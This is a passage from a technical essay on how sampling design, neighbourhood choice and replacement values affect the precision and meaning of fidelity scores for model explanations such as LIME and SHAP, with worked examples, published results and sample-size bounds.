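With the lists ½, ¼, … for one feature and ½, ¾, … for the other, points 0 to 3 are (0, 0), (½, ½), (¼, ¾) and (¾, ¼). Each quarter of either axis contains one point, and so does each quadrant of the square. (Software often visits the points in a slightly different order.)

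The table gives the standard error of the mean squared error when it is estimated from 64 points on the square. It also includes a second model, $z_1z_2$, whose best linear surrogate is the constant 0 and whose true mean squared error is 0.111. The Sobol points are scrambled, which randomises them but keeps them evenly spread.

| Sampling method | Model $z_1+z_2^2$ | Model $z_1z_2$ |
|---|---|---|
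| Independent random draws | 0.0119 | 0.0208 |
| One draw in each cell of an 8 × 8 grid | 0.0073 | 0.0065 |
| Latin hypercube | 0.0010 | 0.0111 |
| Scrambled Sobol | 0.0010 | 0.0038 |

For $z_1+z_2^2$, the squared error depends on $z_2$ alone. A Latin hypercube cuts that axis into 64 slices, while the grid cuts it into eight. For $z_1z_2$, the Latin hypercube removes the 71% of the variance that comes from either input alone, but not the rest, which comes from their combination.

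Most neighbourhoods aren't uniform squares. If the columns are independent, we can pass each coordinate through the inverse of that column's cumulative distribution function, which turns points spread evenly over the cube into points spread evenly under, say, a normal distribution. This works best when the program draws directly from the weighted distribution, so that every point counts equally.

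### Many features and sharp jumps

Van Huffel and colleagues give the classical rate for sequences such as Sobol's, under which the discrepancy falls in proportion to $(\log n)^d/n$. For one or two features, this is much better than the $1/\sqrt n$ of random sampling. For 10 features and 1,000 points, the expression equals about 250,000, although a discrepancy can never exceed 1. It keeps growing until $n$ reaches 22,000 and doesn't drop below $1/\sqrt n$ until about $10^{39}$ points. The rate leaves out a constant factor, which may be small, but at realistic sample sizes it gives no useful guarantee.

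Sobol points can still work well in 10 dimensions, because the rate describes the worst case. Van Huffel and colleagues note that success in high dimensions often depends on a few variables mattering much more than the rest. If we add eight inputs that the model $z_1+z_2^2$ ignores, the Latin hypercube's standard error stays at 0.0010, because the squared error still depends on one input. A loan model that mostly uses debt and missed payments would therefore be a good candidate for evenly spread samples, but an image classifier that uses hundreds of regions might not be.

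The gain also depends on smoothness and on how many features determine where the surrogate fails. Suppose a surrogate with 10 features fails in 1% of the neighbourhood, and we estimate that share from 1,000 points. If the failures fill one narrow range of a single feature, a Latin hypercube always puts 9 to 11 points there, while random sampling puts 10 there on average, with a standard deviation of about 3. But if the surrogate fails only when all ten features are in the lower 63% of their ranges (0.63¹⁰ ≈ 0.01), the Latin hypercube reduces the variance of the estimate by only 6%, and so its standard error by 3%.

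The Koksma-Hlawka inequality gives no guarantee for many classifiers, because the Hardy-Krause variation is infinite when the predicted class changes across a diagonal boundary. Spreading the samples evenly may still help in these cases, but the inequality can't be used to calculate how much.

### Error bars for evenly spread points

The usual standard error, $s/\sqrt n$, assumes independent draws. For the ten midpoints it is 0.026, six times the actual error. It can also be far too small, for example when the squared error rises and falls with the same spacing as the points, so that every point lands on a low value.

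A user also can't tell from a fixed sequence whether a sample size is good or bad. Van Huffel and colleagues estimated the mean of the borehole function, a standard eight-input test function that models water flow between two aquifers. With unscrambled Sobol points, the absolute error was 0.18 at 60 points, 0.49 at 100, 0.57 at 260 and 0.10 at 300. Their own method trains a neural network to produce low-discrepancy sequences, with the training weighted in this test towards the most influential inputs. Its error was 0.02 at 260 points, but it also rose and fell as points were added.

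Powers of two are safer sample sizes for Sobol points, because only at those sizes are the points fully balanced over the boxes. Van Huffel and colleagues cite a result that, among the first 16,384 points of the Sobol sequence's one-dimensional relative, no sample size between two powers of two has a lower discrepancy than the smaller power. So 1,024 points are a better choice than 1,000, or even 1,500.

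Randomising the whole set makes it possible to calculate an error bar again. The simplest way is to shift all the points by the same random amount and wrap any that leave the range round to the other side. With a random shift, ten equally spaced points along $z_2$ give an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 0.0040. Scrambling randomises Sobol points by permuting their digits at random.

To measure the error, an auditor could split 1,024 model calls into eight independently scrambled sets of 128, score the explanation on each set, and divide the standard deviation of the eight scores by $\sqrt8$. Eight sets of 128 cover the space less evenly than one set of 1,024, and an error bar from only eight scores is itself uncertain by about a quarter.

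Bell, Devanathan and Boyd (2024), in *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression*, applied the formula for independent draws to a single Sobol sample. They say this has no theoretical guarantee but gave good estimates in practice. They tested this on one artificial dataset with 100 features, dividing a regression's overall $R^2$ among the features, so the result is weak evidence about a local fidelity score.

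### Random masks keep about half the regions

LIME keeps each region of an image with probability one half, so every possible mask (a choice of which regions to keep) is equally likely. But far more masks keep about half the regions than keep nearly all or nearly none. With 50 regions, 95% of masks keep between 18 and 32, and the chance that a sample of 1,000 masks includes any that keep 40 or more is about 1%. With 200 regions, nearly all masks keep between 43% and 57% of the regions.

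*Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2024) examines how this affects explanations. If a classifier no longer recognises the object when half the image is missing, nearly all its outputs are close to zero, and the surrogate has almost no variation to fit. In a photograph of a hyena, LIME's coefficients highlighted part of the image when there were 50 regions, but became small and nearly equal as the number rose to 200.

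Their remedy stratifies the masks by the number of regions kept. For each mask, the program draws a probability $q$ uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeps each of the $k$ regions with that probability. Every count from 0 to $k$ is then equally likely. To undo the change of distribution, the program multiplies the LIME weight of a mask that keeps $i$ regions by

$$\frac{(k+1)\binom{k}{i}}{2^k}.$$

Rashid and colleagues tested this on 150 ImageNet photographs with 50 to 200 regions, using 1,000 masks and ten runs per setting. The model's outputs covered much more of their possible range, the coefficients differed more from region to region, and the average $R^2$ was higher.

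They measured properties of the explanation and its fit, not the error of a fidelity score, and the correction factor makes similar gains in the score unlikely. With 50 regions, the factor is 5.7 for a mask that keeps 25 of them, 0.0005 for one that keeps 40 and about $10^{-14}$ for the whole image. The new masks therefore have almost no effect on the result. The factor alone reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 masks to about 250 with 50 regions and 125 with 200 regions.

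A surrogate with 200 coefficients can easily overfit 125 effective samples, which could explain some of the higher $R^2$. Noise could also make the coefficients differ more, but it probably doesn't explain everything, because the averaged explanations of the hyena kept highlighting the same spot when the regions changed.

An auditor who wants the score to reflect nearly whole images has to drop the correction and accept a different target value. To keep LIME's target and still gain precision, the program could use proportional stratified sampling, which gives each count its normal share of the masks.

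### Trying every mask

With few regions, the program can query every mask once. Six regions have 64 masks, ten have 1,024 and twelve have 4,096, still below LIME's default of 5,000 samples for tabular data. Twenty regions have about a million. A score computed from all the masks, with the right weights, equals the target value and has no sampling error. With six regions, 64 random draws with replacement would miss about 23 of the 64 masks.

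Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, did this for artificial images with at most six objects. They knew the correct importance of each object, so they could measure the explanation's error directly. On one task, the distance between LIME's explanation and the correct one fell from 0.87 with the smallest sample to 0.06 with the largest, where 0 is a perfect match. They didn't measure the error of a fidelity score, but enumeration removes sampling error from fidelity scores too.

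Partial enumeration, in which the program never repeats a mask, multiplies the standard error by about $\sqrt{1-n/N}$, where $n$ is the number of masks sampled and $N$ is the number of possible masks. With ten regions, 512 different masks give a standard error 29% lower than 512 independent draws. With 50 regions, repeats are so rare that avoiding them makes no difference.

### Sobol masks for images

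*Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (Fel, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) uses Sobol sequences to generate the masks for an explanation method. The masks can partly darken a region, so each region has a value between 0 and 1. A region's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of the output's variance that involves the region, alone or in combination with others.

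To estimate the index, the program draws two sets of masks, $A$ and $B$. For each region, it makes a copy of $A$ with that region's values taken from $B$ and measures how much the model's output changes. With 121 regions and 32 masks per set, this takes $32\times(121+2)=3{,}936$ model calls.

Fel and colleagues compared their method with RISE, which averages random on/off masks weighted by the model's output. For 500 images, they used each method to rank the regions by importance, then correlated the ranking with that method's ranking after 10,000 model calls.

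| Model calls | Sobol method | RISE |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| 7,000 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

We can't credit the whole gap to even spread, because the methods also use different masks and a different formula for importance. A Sobol sequence also always starts with the same points. Unless Fel and colleagues rescrambled it for each run, the run with 7,000 calls shared most of its masks with the reference run, which would raise the correlation. A fairer test would keep their formula and replace the Sobol masks with random ones.

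They also scored the explanations with the deletion test, which removes the most important pixels first and tracks the model's confidence, so a lower score is better. On 2,000 images the score improved from 0.151 with 492 calls to 0.121 with 2,460, and stayed level up to 3,936. This shows how many calls the explanation needs, but not how precisely the test measures an explanation.

An experiment on text by Fel and colleagues suggests that the share of the input a mask removes can matter more than even spread. For a BERT model that classifies film reviews, two variants of their method had deletion scores of 0.662 and 0.598 when the masks removed about half the words. Deleting one word at a time, without sampling, scored better, at 0.531. When they changed the masks to remove far fewer words, their score improved to 0.527.

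### Evenly spread orderings of the features

SHAP calculates each feature's importance as an average over orderings of the features. For each ordering, the program adds the features one by one and records how much each one changes the model's output. Ten features have 3.6 million orderings, so software usually uses only a sample of them.

Mitchell and colleagues defined a discrepancy for orderings, based on how many pairs of features two orderings put in a different order, and compared several ways of choosing orderings. Their baseline was antithetic sampling, which pairs each random ordering with its reverse. Herding picks each new ordering to differ as much as possible from the earlier ones. The orthogonal method turns perpendicular directions on a sphere into orderings, and the Sobol method does the same with Sobol points. With 1,000 orderings, the discrepancies were as follows.

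| Method | 10 features | 50 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antithetic | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| Herding | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.026 |
| Orthogonal | 0.022 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| Sobol | 0.018 | 0.022 | 0.023 |

The best method halves the discrepancy with 10 features but lowers it by only about 15% with 200. Herding also took 243 seconds to choose its orderings for 200 features, compared with 2 seconds for Sobol.

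Lower discrepancy didn't always mean lower error in the explanation. For decision-tree models on six tabular datasets, where exact importance values were available, the Sobol method did worse than antithetic sampling on four. The orthogonal method beat antithetic sampling on all six once the sample was large enough. On eight photographs, each divided into 256 tiles, the Sobol method had the lowest estimated error every time.

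Bell and colleagues turn a Sobol point into an ordering more simply, by sorting its coordinates. In their regression test, this method did as well as the mapping through a sphere.

### Planned designs in Green LIME

*Green LIME* (2025) replaces random samples with a planned design. It chooses the points that would determine a linear surrogate's coefficients most precisely, given the locality kernel. With one feature, the best design has two positions, one on each side of the explained input. The method also samples the explained input and scatters any remaining samples close to the planned positions.

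The test used a one-feature curve, explained at 11 points with 10 samples each, and was repeated 100 times. The planned design had a lower average weighted squared error than LIME at 10 of the 11 points, with reductions ranging from almost nothing to 21%. At the last point, on the edge of the range, its error was 35% higher than LIME's.

*Green LIME* scored both methods on the same even grid of 1,001 points, so measurement error was negligible and the differences in score come from the explanations. It is sensible to use different points for fitting and scoring, because a design that is good for fitting can be terrible for scoring.

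In the running example, the best design for a linear surrogate on the square puts all its points at the four corners. There $z_2^2$ is always 1, so the fitted surrogate, $z_1+1$, matches the model exactly at the sampled points and has an in-sample $R^2$ of 1. But over the whole square its mean squared error is 0.533 and its true $R^2$ is −0.26, so it fits worse than a constant. Adding the centre point changes the surrogate to $z_1+0.8$, which lowers the in-sample $R^2$ to 0.83 and raises the true $R^2$ to 0.27.

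### Using even spread to score an explanation

None of these studies of explanations measured how far a fidelity score lies from its target value. The borehole test is the closest evidence, because a fidelity score based on mean squared error is also the average of one function over a region. Discrepancy theory applies directly to the score for the same reason. The size of an explanation method's gain from even spread doesn't carry over to the score, because the score averages a different function.

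Antithetic sampling, which pairs each point with its mirror image, can make a fidelity score less reliable. It helps when the two points have errors in opposite directions, which then cancel. But a linear surrogate already captures the part of the model that changes sign under reflection, at least for a smooth model in a small, symmetric neighbourhood. The remaining error comes mostly from curvature, which is the same on both sides. In the running example, $z$ and $-z$ have the same squared error, so the second call in each pair adds no information. Ten points in five mirrored pairs have a standard error of 0.043, compared with 0.030 for ten independent draws.

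Fixed sequences can also undo the separation between fitting and evaluation samples. If a program fits the surrogate on the first 1,024 points of an unscrambled Sobol sequence and then draws 1,024 evaluation points from a new generator, it gets the same points, and the fidelity score is in-sample. Taking the next 1,024 points of the sequence avoids the repetition, but the sequence places those points in the gaps between the earlier ones, so they aren't independent of the fitting sample. Scrambling the evaluation sample with its own random seed solves both problems and requires no extra calls to the model.

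## When the samples come from the wrong region

Spreading samples evenly helps only if they cover the neighbourhood the user meant to ask about. Otherwise, extra samples only give a more precise estimate of the fidelity score for the wrong neighbourhood.

In the running example, suppose the auditor cares about small changes, with both inputs between −½ and ½, but the software draws from the full square. The explanation is still $z_1+\tfrac13$. On the inner square $z_2^2$ has mean $\tfrac1{12}$ and $z_2^4$ has mean $\tfrac1{80}$, so the exact mean squared error is

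$$\tfrac{1}{80}-\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac19=\tfrac{49}{720}\approx0.0681.$$

The variance of the model's output there is $\tfrac1{12}+\tfrac1{180}=\tfrac{4}{45}$, which gives $R^2=\tfrac{15}{64}$.

| Score | Full square | Inner square |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.0889 | 0.0681 |
| Infidelity | 0.200 | 0.0125 |
| $R^2$ | 0.789 | 0.234 |

Two of the scores improve, but $R^2$ drops sharply because the model's output varies much less in the smaller region, while the surrogate's error shrinks only a little. Nearly all of that error comes from the surrogate's constant term. The best surrogate on the inner square, $z_1+\tfrac1{12}$, has the same slopes and an $R^2$ of 0.94.

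Measured on the full square, the mean squared error is too high by 0.0208. With 21 samples, the standard error is about the same size. With a million samples, it is 0.0001, so the estimate is more than 200 standard errors above the intended value. Bootstrapping or drawing fresh samples wouldn't reveal this bias, because both methods use samples from the same region.

The auditor could discard every sample outside the inner square and rescore the explanation without calling the model again. With the two columns here, that keeps a quarter of the samples, but with 10 columns it would keep only one in 1,024, and with 20 about one in a million.

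### Fidelity at different radii

Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed how much LIME's fidelity score depends on the region where it is measured. They drew points uniformly inside a sphere around the explained input and measured how well the surrogate agreed with the model on those points. Because the sphere isn't used to fit the surrogate, they could change its radius without changing the explanation.

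One experiment used LIME to explain three predictions of a random forest trained on an artificial dataset of two interlocking half-moons. LIME's fidelity was clearly lower in small spheres around the input than in large ones. LIME draws samples across the whole range of the data, so its straight line followed the overall split between the moons instead of the boundary near the input. That line scores well in a large sphere, but someone asking about one prediction probably wants to know about the nearby boundary.

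The evaluation on four real datasets used spheres with a radius of 5% of the distance to the farthest data point. A narrower kernel raised LIME's average fidelity by 0.01 to 0.03 on three datasets and lowered it on the fourth. The proposed method searches outward for the nearest point that the model classifies differently and fits the surrogate to samples around that point. It scored between 0.79 and 0.98, compared with 0.64 to 0.86 for LIME, so centring the fitting sample on the evaluation region did not give the best fidelity.

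A sphere can also be too small. If it contains no decision boundary, the model predicts one class throughout, and the agreement score (the area under the ROC curve) is undefined.

*Understanding surrogate explanations* (2021) reports the opposite trend, with accuracy falling as the radius grows. That study refitted the surrogate at every radius, and a small region usually has a simpler boundary to copy. It trained 500 surrogates at each radius, each on a separate draw of samples. As the radius grew, the differences among surrogates at the same radius increased only slightly, while the accuracy and the coefficients changed a lot. The region therefore mattered more than random variation between draws.

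A radius is also hard to interpret without a measure of distance. In 20 dimensions, a cube that extends 1 from its centre along each axis has corners about 4.5 from the centre. Tan and colleagues found that, with the same sampling width, fidelity peaked at a smaller radius in a cube than in a ball. They conclude that the sampling distribution should depend on the radius the user wants to explain. ExpProof's comparison of normal and uniform samples suggests that the shape of the distribution matters too.

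### Inputs unlike the training data

A sample can be close to the explained input and still be unlike any real input. LIME draws each column of a table separately, which ignores the relationships between columns. Suppose applicants' income and debt are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.9. If we draw them separately, about 30% of the samples have a larger mismatch between the two than 99.9% of real applicants do.

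The model had no such applicants in its training data, so its outputs for them are extrapolations. A neural network might return almost anything there, and a forest returns the value of whichever leaf the applicant lands in. A fidelity score that includes these samples partly measures how well the surrogate imitates the extrapolation. The locality kernel doesn't solve this because it measures distance, not plausibility. With LEMON's widest kernels, most scoring samples were also far from any real data.

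Masking also produces unusual images, since few photographs contain a black square. The model's output for such an image may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary photographs, though it could matter to someone worried about tampering.

### Perfect explanations with imperfect scores

Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, tested fidelity scores on explanations they considered perfect. They trained a decision tree to predict a number from the shapes in an image. The tree makes each prediction by checking one pixel after another, so the pixels on its path are exactly the ones it used. They weighted each of these pixels by the tree's impurity criterion, which measures how well a check sorted the training images, and scored the explanations of 2,000 images.

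The faithfulness correlation averaged 0.787, with a standard deviation of 0.296, where 1 is a perfect score. The faithfulness estimate, a similar correlation computed by perturbing one region at a time, averaged 0.775, with a standard deviation of 0.289.

The true correlation must be below 1 for many images, because having too few samples can't explain the shortfall. If an explanation's true correlation is 1, all possible subsets of pixels lie on one straight line, so any sample of them also has a correlation of 1. The choice of images doesn't explain the shortfall either, since the standard error of the average is only 0.007.

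The standard deviation of 0.296 measures how much scores differ between images, not how much they vary when one image is measured repeatedly. If the researchers kept Quantus's default of 100 random subsets, the score for an image with a true correlation of 0.5 would have a standard error of about 0.075, which would account for 6% of the variance. Sampling error could account for more because these explanations highlight very few pixels. If 15 pixels matter and each subset contains 1% of the image, about 86 of the 100 subsets miss all of them. However, the faithfulness estimate goes through the pixels in order of importance instead of drawing random subsets, and its scores have almost the same spread. Most of the spread is therefore probably real variation between target values.

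The choice of perturbation is a more likely cause. The first test used shapes on a black background, where a blacked-out pixel often looks normal. On textured backgrounds, the two averages fell to 0.298 and 0.487. Average infidelity, which should be 0, rose from 6 to 86 million, and the worst image contributed more than a quarter of that average. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute these changes to unrealistic inputs. That is plausible, but the background wasn't the only difference, because the second test also used a newly trained tree.

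Some of the shortfall may not come from unrealistic inputs. Suppose a tree returns 1 if pixels A and B are both bright and 0 otherwise, and the image has four bright pixels, A to D. The natural explanation gives A and B an importance of 1 each, and C and D an importance of 0. There are six ways to black out two of the four pixels.

| Pixels removed | Summed importance | Drop in output |
|---|---|---|
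| A and B | 2 | 1 |
| One of A or B, with C or D (four pairs) | 1 | 1 |
| C and D | 0 | 0 |

The correlation over all six pairs is $\sqrt{0.6}\approx0.77$, and its closeness to the published averages is a coincidence. The explanation identifies the right pixels and we have tried every subset, but the output can't fall twice, so the drops don't add up as a perfect score would require. Similarly, if the tree takes a branch because a pixel is black, that pixel gets some importance, but replacing it with black doesn't change the output.

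Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that current metrics are too unreliable for real use. Their results do show that a score well below 1 doesn't prove an explanation is bad. But an explanation can correctly list the pixels the tree used without correctly predicting what happens when someone blacks them out. To separate the causes of a low score, one could rescore the same explanations of the same tree with more subsets, and then with different replacement values.

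### Replacement values that reorder the methods

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) used the deletion test to compare more than 15 explanation methods for an image classifier on over 2,000 photographs. They varied the replacement value, with options that included noise, single colours and shuffled patches, and the ranking of the methods changed greatly depending on which replacement they used.

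This happens even with a linear model. Picard and colleagues prove that replacing features with zero favours methods that multiply each weight by the feature's value, while adding uniform noise favours methods that use the weight alone. Suppose a loan model measures debt in thousands of dollars and adds 0.02 to its score for each thousand and 0.3 for each missed payment. An applicant owes $40,000 and has missed one payment. Setting debt to zero changes the score by 0.8, and setting missed payments to zero changes it by 0.3, so debt ranks higher. Adding a random amount between 0 and 1 to each feature changes the score by an average of 0.01 for debt and 0.15 for missed payments, so missed payments rank higher. Both rankings are exact, so more samples wouldn't make them agree.

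None of the standard replacements they tested removed the information in an image while keeping the image realistic. They also ran the insertion test, which starts from an image made entirely of the replacement. The test's rankings were more stable, but 80% of its score came from images far from the training data. A stable ranking can mean that every method was tested in the same unsuitable region.

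Narrow error bars can mislead for the same reason. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, ran the deletion test on a classifier of breast MRI scans, comparing replacement values with attention masking, which makes the network ignore a region completely. Lower scores are better, and brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Order of removal | Black replacement | Attention masking |
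|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 (0.348 to 0.363) | 0.512 (0.479 to 0.546) |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 (0.338 to 0.356) | 0.336 (0.314 to 0.358) |

The explanation method Grad-CAM seems hardly better than chance with black replacement but far better with attention masking. The intervals are narrowest for black replacement, where the test distinguishes least between the methods. Poolpol and colleagues also report that the two best methods swapped ranks between strategies, but this is weaker evidence because the two never differed by more than 0.01, well within the error bars.

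Some scores depend less on the replacement than others. In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues (2023) ranked nine methods and three dummy explanations, one of which was random noise, using black, white, random and uniform replacements. For the Selectivity score, which removes whole patches, the rank correlations between replacements were all above 0.85. For two other scores, some of the correlations were below 0.2. No faithfulness score consistently ranked the dummies last.

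### Fine-tuning the model on incomplete inputs

Another approach is to train the model on inputs with missing features. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2025) extend their earlier method for graphs, which deletes a random part of the explanation instead of all of it. The new method has three steps.

1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on inputs with a random share of their features removed, up to a limit such as 10%.
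2. To score an explanation, remove a random part of the features it names, without exceeding the same limit. For an image of 1,000 pixels, this means at most 100, even if half of a 400-pixel explanation would be 200.
3. Record how much the copy's accuracy falls. A second score removes features outside the explanation, where a good explanation should cause little loss.

An older method, ROAR, retrains the model on inputs with the explanation's top features deleted. The model can then use the pattern of deletions to predict the class. F-Fidelity avoids this by using training masks that don't depend on any explanation.

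The method assumes that the fine-tuned copy still behaves like the original, because the score measures the copy. It also requires access to the model's parameters and some training data, which an outside auditor of a black-box model may not have. The limit keeps the number of missing features within the range used in fine-tuning, but it doesn't control their arrangement. Fine-tuning removes features from all over the input, whereas scoring may remove them mostly from one object.

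Zheng and colleagues tested F-Fidelity by replacing increasing shares of a good explanation with noise, which gave six versions with a known order of quality. The table shows how well each score recovered that order for Grad-CAM explanations on two image datasets when the score was computed by removing the important features. A value of 1 means the correct order and −1 the exact reverse.

| Score | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
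|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | −0.81 | 0.97 |
| ROAR | −0.99 | −0.63 |
| Random removal without fine-tuning | −0.20 | 1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | 0.60 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, plain removal ranked the explanations almost backwards, and F-Fidelity ranked them better but still imperfectly. On two text datasets, plain removal did as well as F-Fidelity because those models still worked well with words missing. Zheng and colleagues therefore suggest measuring the model's accuracy with different shares of the input removed, and using plain removal if accuracy stays high. These experiments only check the order of explanations, so they don't show whether a particular score is close to its target value.

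### Choosing a target and missing it

Shanklin and colleagues describe a faithfulness score by its specification, which consists of the comparisons used, the model responses that count in the explanation's favour, and the method of combining them. The neighbourhood is part of this specification.

If two auditors agree to measure the inner square but one auditor's software samples the full square, that auditor's score is wrong, and correct sampling will fix it. If one auditor wants to measure the inner square and the other the full square, both scores can be exact, and the auditors need to argue about which question to ask. Shanklin and colleagues think that most disagreement between published scores is of this second kind. They leave open how to classify the choice of replacement values. Painting a region black might be part of the question, or a crude way to approximate an agreed idea of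 the region being absent.

One objection is that no region can be the wrong one because no neighbourhood is privileged. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) comes close to this view. It notes that every perturbation distribution brings its own bias, and presents its scores as valid only under its own protocol. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues take the same position in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026). When they changed how they trained a brain-scan classifier, its explanations' insertion score improved from 0.73 to 0.78, but their deletion score worsened from 0.36 to 0.41.

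People who report their protocol honestly can still pick the one that suits them. Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, compared three explanation methods on chest X-rays using 18 combinations of common settings. They could make any of the three rank first by choosing the combination. They propose averaging each method's rank over all the settings. This makes manipulation harder, but the method with the best average could still do badly in the one neighbourhood that matters to a user.

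A better reply to the objection is that a stated use can rule out some neighbourhoods. *On the overlooked issue of defining explanation objectives for local-surrogate explainers* (2021) points out that the neighbourhood determines what a surrogate's explanation means, so someone who knows what the explanation is for has grounds for choosing one. Shanklin and colleagues discuss credit notices. A notice explains why the bank refused an application instead of approving it, so the natural comparison is with approved applicants. An example in the official interpretation of the regulation uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Notices are also meant to show people where they fell short, which again favours comparisons near the threshold.

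These reasons count against a comparison that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo used to illustrate their procedure. Their reference applicant was at a favourable 75th percentile on every feature, which may be far above what approval requires.

An explanation's stated use doesn't always determine how to rank the reasons it gives. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit utilisation together raise the log-odds of default by 4, but neither has any effect alone. Delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The Wells Fargo procedure splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice with room for two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed reasons. The regulation doesn't specify how to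 rank reasons that act together, so the bank would still have to justify its choice.

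## How many samples an average score needs

Once an auditor has chosen a neighbourhood and a score, the number of samples needed depends on the precision the auditor wants. Typically, the estimate must fall within a margin $\eta$ of the target value in at least 95% of repeated draws. We can calculate the sample size from the range of values a single squared error can take, or from how much the squared errors actually vary. In the running example, the two sample sizes differ by a factor of ten.

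Both calculations assume independent, equally weighted draws and an explanation that doesn't depend on them.

### Sample size from the range

Hoeffding's inequality, which Crabbé and van der Schaar used for their symmetry metrics, requires only that the quantity being averaged has a bounded range. Here that quantity is the loss $\ell$. We assume that every loss lies in an interval of length $b$, and we write $\mu$ for the target value. The argument has four steps.

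1. For any $\lambda>0$, the average of $e^{\lambda(\ell-\mu)}$ is at most $e^{\lambda^2b^2/8}$, whatever the distribution of $\ell$ within its interval.
2. The draws are independent, so the exponential of $\lambda$ times the sum of $n$ deviations has an average of at most $e^{n\lambda^2b^2/8}$.
3. A positive quantity can't often be much larger than its average. The chance that the estimate is too high by $\eta$ or more is therefore at most $e^{-n\lambda\eta+n\lambda^2b^2/8}$.
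4. Setting $\lambda=4\eta/b^2$ makes this smallest, at $e^{-2n\eta^2/b^2}$. The same bound holds for estimates that are too low, which doubles the total.

If the total chance of a larger error is to be at most $\delta$, the sample size must satisfy

$$n\ge\frac{b^2\ln(2/\delta)}{2\eta^2}.$$

For losses between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence ($\delta=0.05$), a margin of 0.05 requires 738 samples and a margin of 0.01 requires 18,445.

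This suits scores that count agreements, because each loss is 0 or 1, so its range is known. ExpProof's fidelity score used 1,000 points per input, which guarantees a margin of 0.043 for any one input. But some agreement scores apply only to part of the data. Dasgupta and colleagues define the consistency of an explanation as the probability that another input with the same explanation also gets the same prediction, so all 738 samples must share that explanation. If only one input in a thousand does, the auditor needs about 738,000 draws to find them, and if every input has its own explanation, no sample size is enough.

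The range of squared errors is harder to establish. In the running example the squared error never exceeds $\tfrac49$, so a margin of 0.01 requires 3,644 samples. But an auditor with only black-box access to the model wouldn't know that limit. The auditor might know only that the model's output lies between −1 and 2, and calculate that the surrogate's lies between −⅔ and 4⁄3. The two outputs could then differ by as much as 8⁄3, so the squared error could reach 7.1, and the same guarantee would require about 933,000 samples.

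### Sample size from the measured spread

The other calculation uses the standard error. If the average of $n$ losses is roughly normal, 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the target value, so

$$n\approx\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{\eta}\right)^2.$$

The running example has $\sigma=0.095$, so a margin of 0.01 requires about 347 samples. The next table also includes Bernstein's inequality, which gives a guarantee based on both the range and the variance.

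| Method | What the auditor must know | Samples for a margin of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | Ranges of the two outputs | about 933,000 |
| Hoeffding | Largest squared error | 3,644 |
| Bernstein | Largest squared error, mean and variance | 754 |
| Normal approximation | Variance | 347 |

Most of the gap between 3,644 and 347 comes from the variance. Hoeffding's inequality has to hold even if half the squared errors are 0 and half are $\tfrac49$, which would give a variance of 0.049. The true variance is 0.009, about 5.5 times smaller. The remaining factor of 1.9 comes from Hoeffding's exponential bound being looser than the tail of a normal distribution. For an agreement score near 50%, where the variance is as large as it can be, only the factor of 1.9 remains. A margin of 0.05 then takes 385 samples by the normal approximation and 738 by Hoeffding's inequality.

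The smaller count relies on a variance that the auditor must estimate, and rare large errors can make that estimate badly wrong. The earlier loan surrogate, which misses a rare jump in the model, has a true mean squared error of 0.0029. For a margin of 0.001, the normal approximation with the true variance gives about 2,370 samples, while Hoeffding's inequality with the true range gives about 115,000. But in the 37% of 100-sample pilot runs that miss the jump, the measured variance is zero, so the auditor needs no more samples according to the normal formula. Hoeffding's inequality can't fail this way because it doesn't use the measured variance.

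The margin should depend on the size of the score. A margin of 0.01 is 11% of the true value in the running example, but more than three times the true value for the loan surrogate.

Neither count depends directly on the number of features, and neither does the standard error. But when a locality kernel weights the samples, extra features can reduce the effective sample size.

In the running example, estimating $R^2$ with a margin of 0.01 takes about 3,200 samples, based on the earlier variance formula for ratios. This is nine times as many as the same margin takes for the mean squared error.

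### Published counts for a reliability score

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, used Hoeffding's inequality to choose sample sizes for the Explanation Reliability Index (ERI). ERI measures how stable an explanation is under small random changes, such as added noise or retraining of the model. Although it doesn't measure fidelity, the sampling problem is the same because ERI depends on the average distance the explanation moves.

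Their formula for distances between 0 and 1 is the one above, but the counts they list are smaller than it gives.

| Margin | Confidence | Listed count | Count from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95% | 150 | 185 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 600 | 738 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 920 | 1,060 |
| 0.02 | 95% | 3,750 | 4,612 |

The listed counts fit $\ln(1/\delta)$, which covers errors in one direction only. Covering both directions requires $\ln(2/\delta)$, and 600 samples then guarantee a margin of 0.05 with about 90% confidence.

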